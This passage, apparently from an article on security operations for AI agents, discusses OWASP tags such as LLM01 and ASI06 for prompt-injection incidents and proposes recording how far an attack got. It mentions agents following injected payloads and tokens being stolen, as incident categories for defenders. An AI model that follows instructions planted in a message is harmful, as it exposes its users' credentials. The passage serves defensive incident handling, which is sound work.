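The tags also don't indicate what order to work in. LLM01 is first in OWASP's ranking, but reviewing the model's resistance to injection can wait until the SOC has revoked the keys and deleted the message. ASI06 and T0081 indicate that something may persist, but not where it is or whether the SOC has removed all of it.

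The outcome line in the example should have a fixed set of values, because neither OWASP list has a tag for how far an attack got. A SOC could use "payload found", "agent followed it" and "harm confirmed". Without such a field, a request for a poem about corn and the theft of the tokens would each add one to the year's LLM01 total. If many companies recorded outcomes this way and shared the totals, OWASP could check its explanation for the low incident count against data from companies that use agents.
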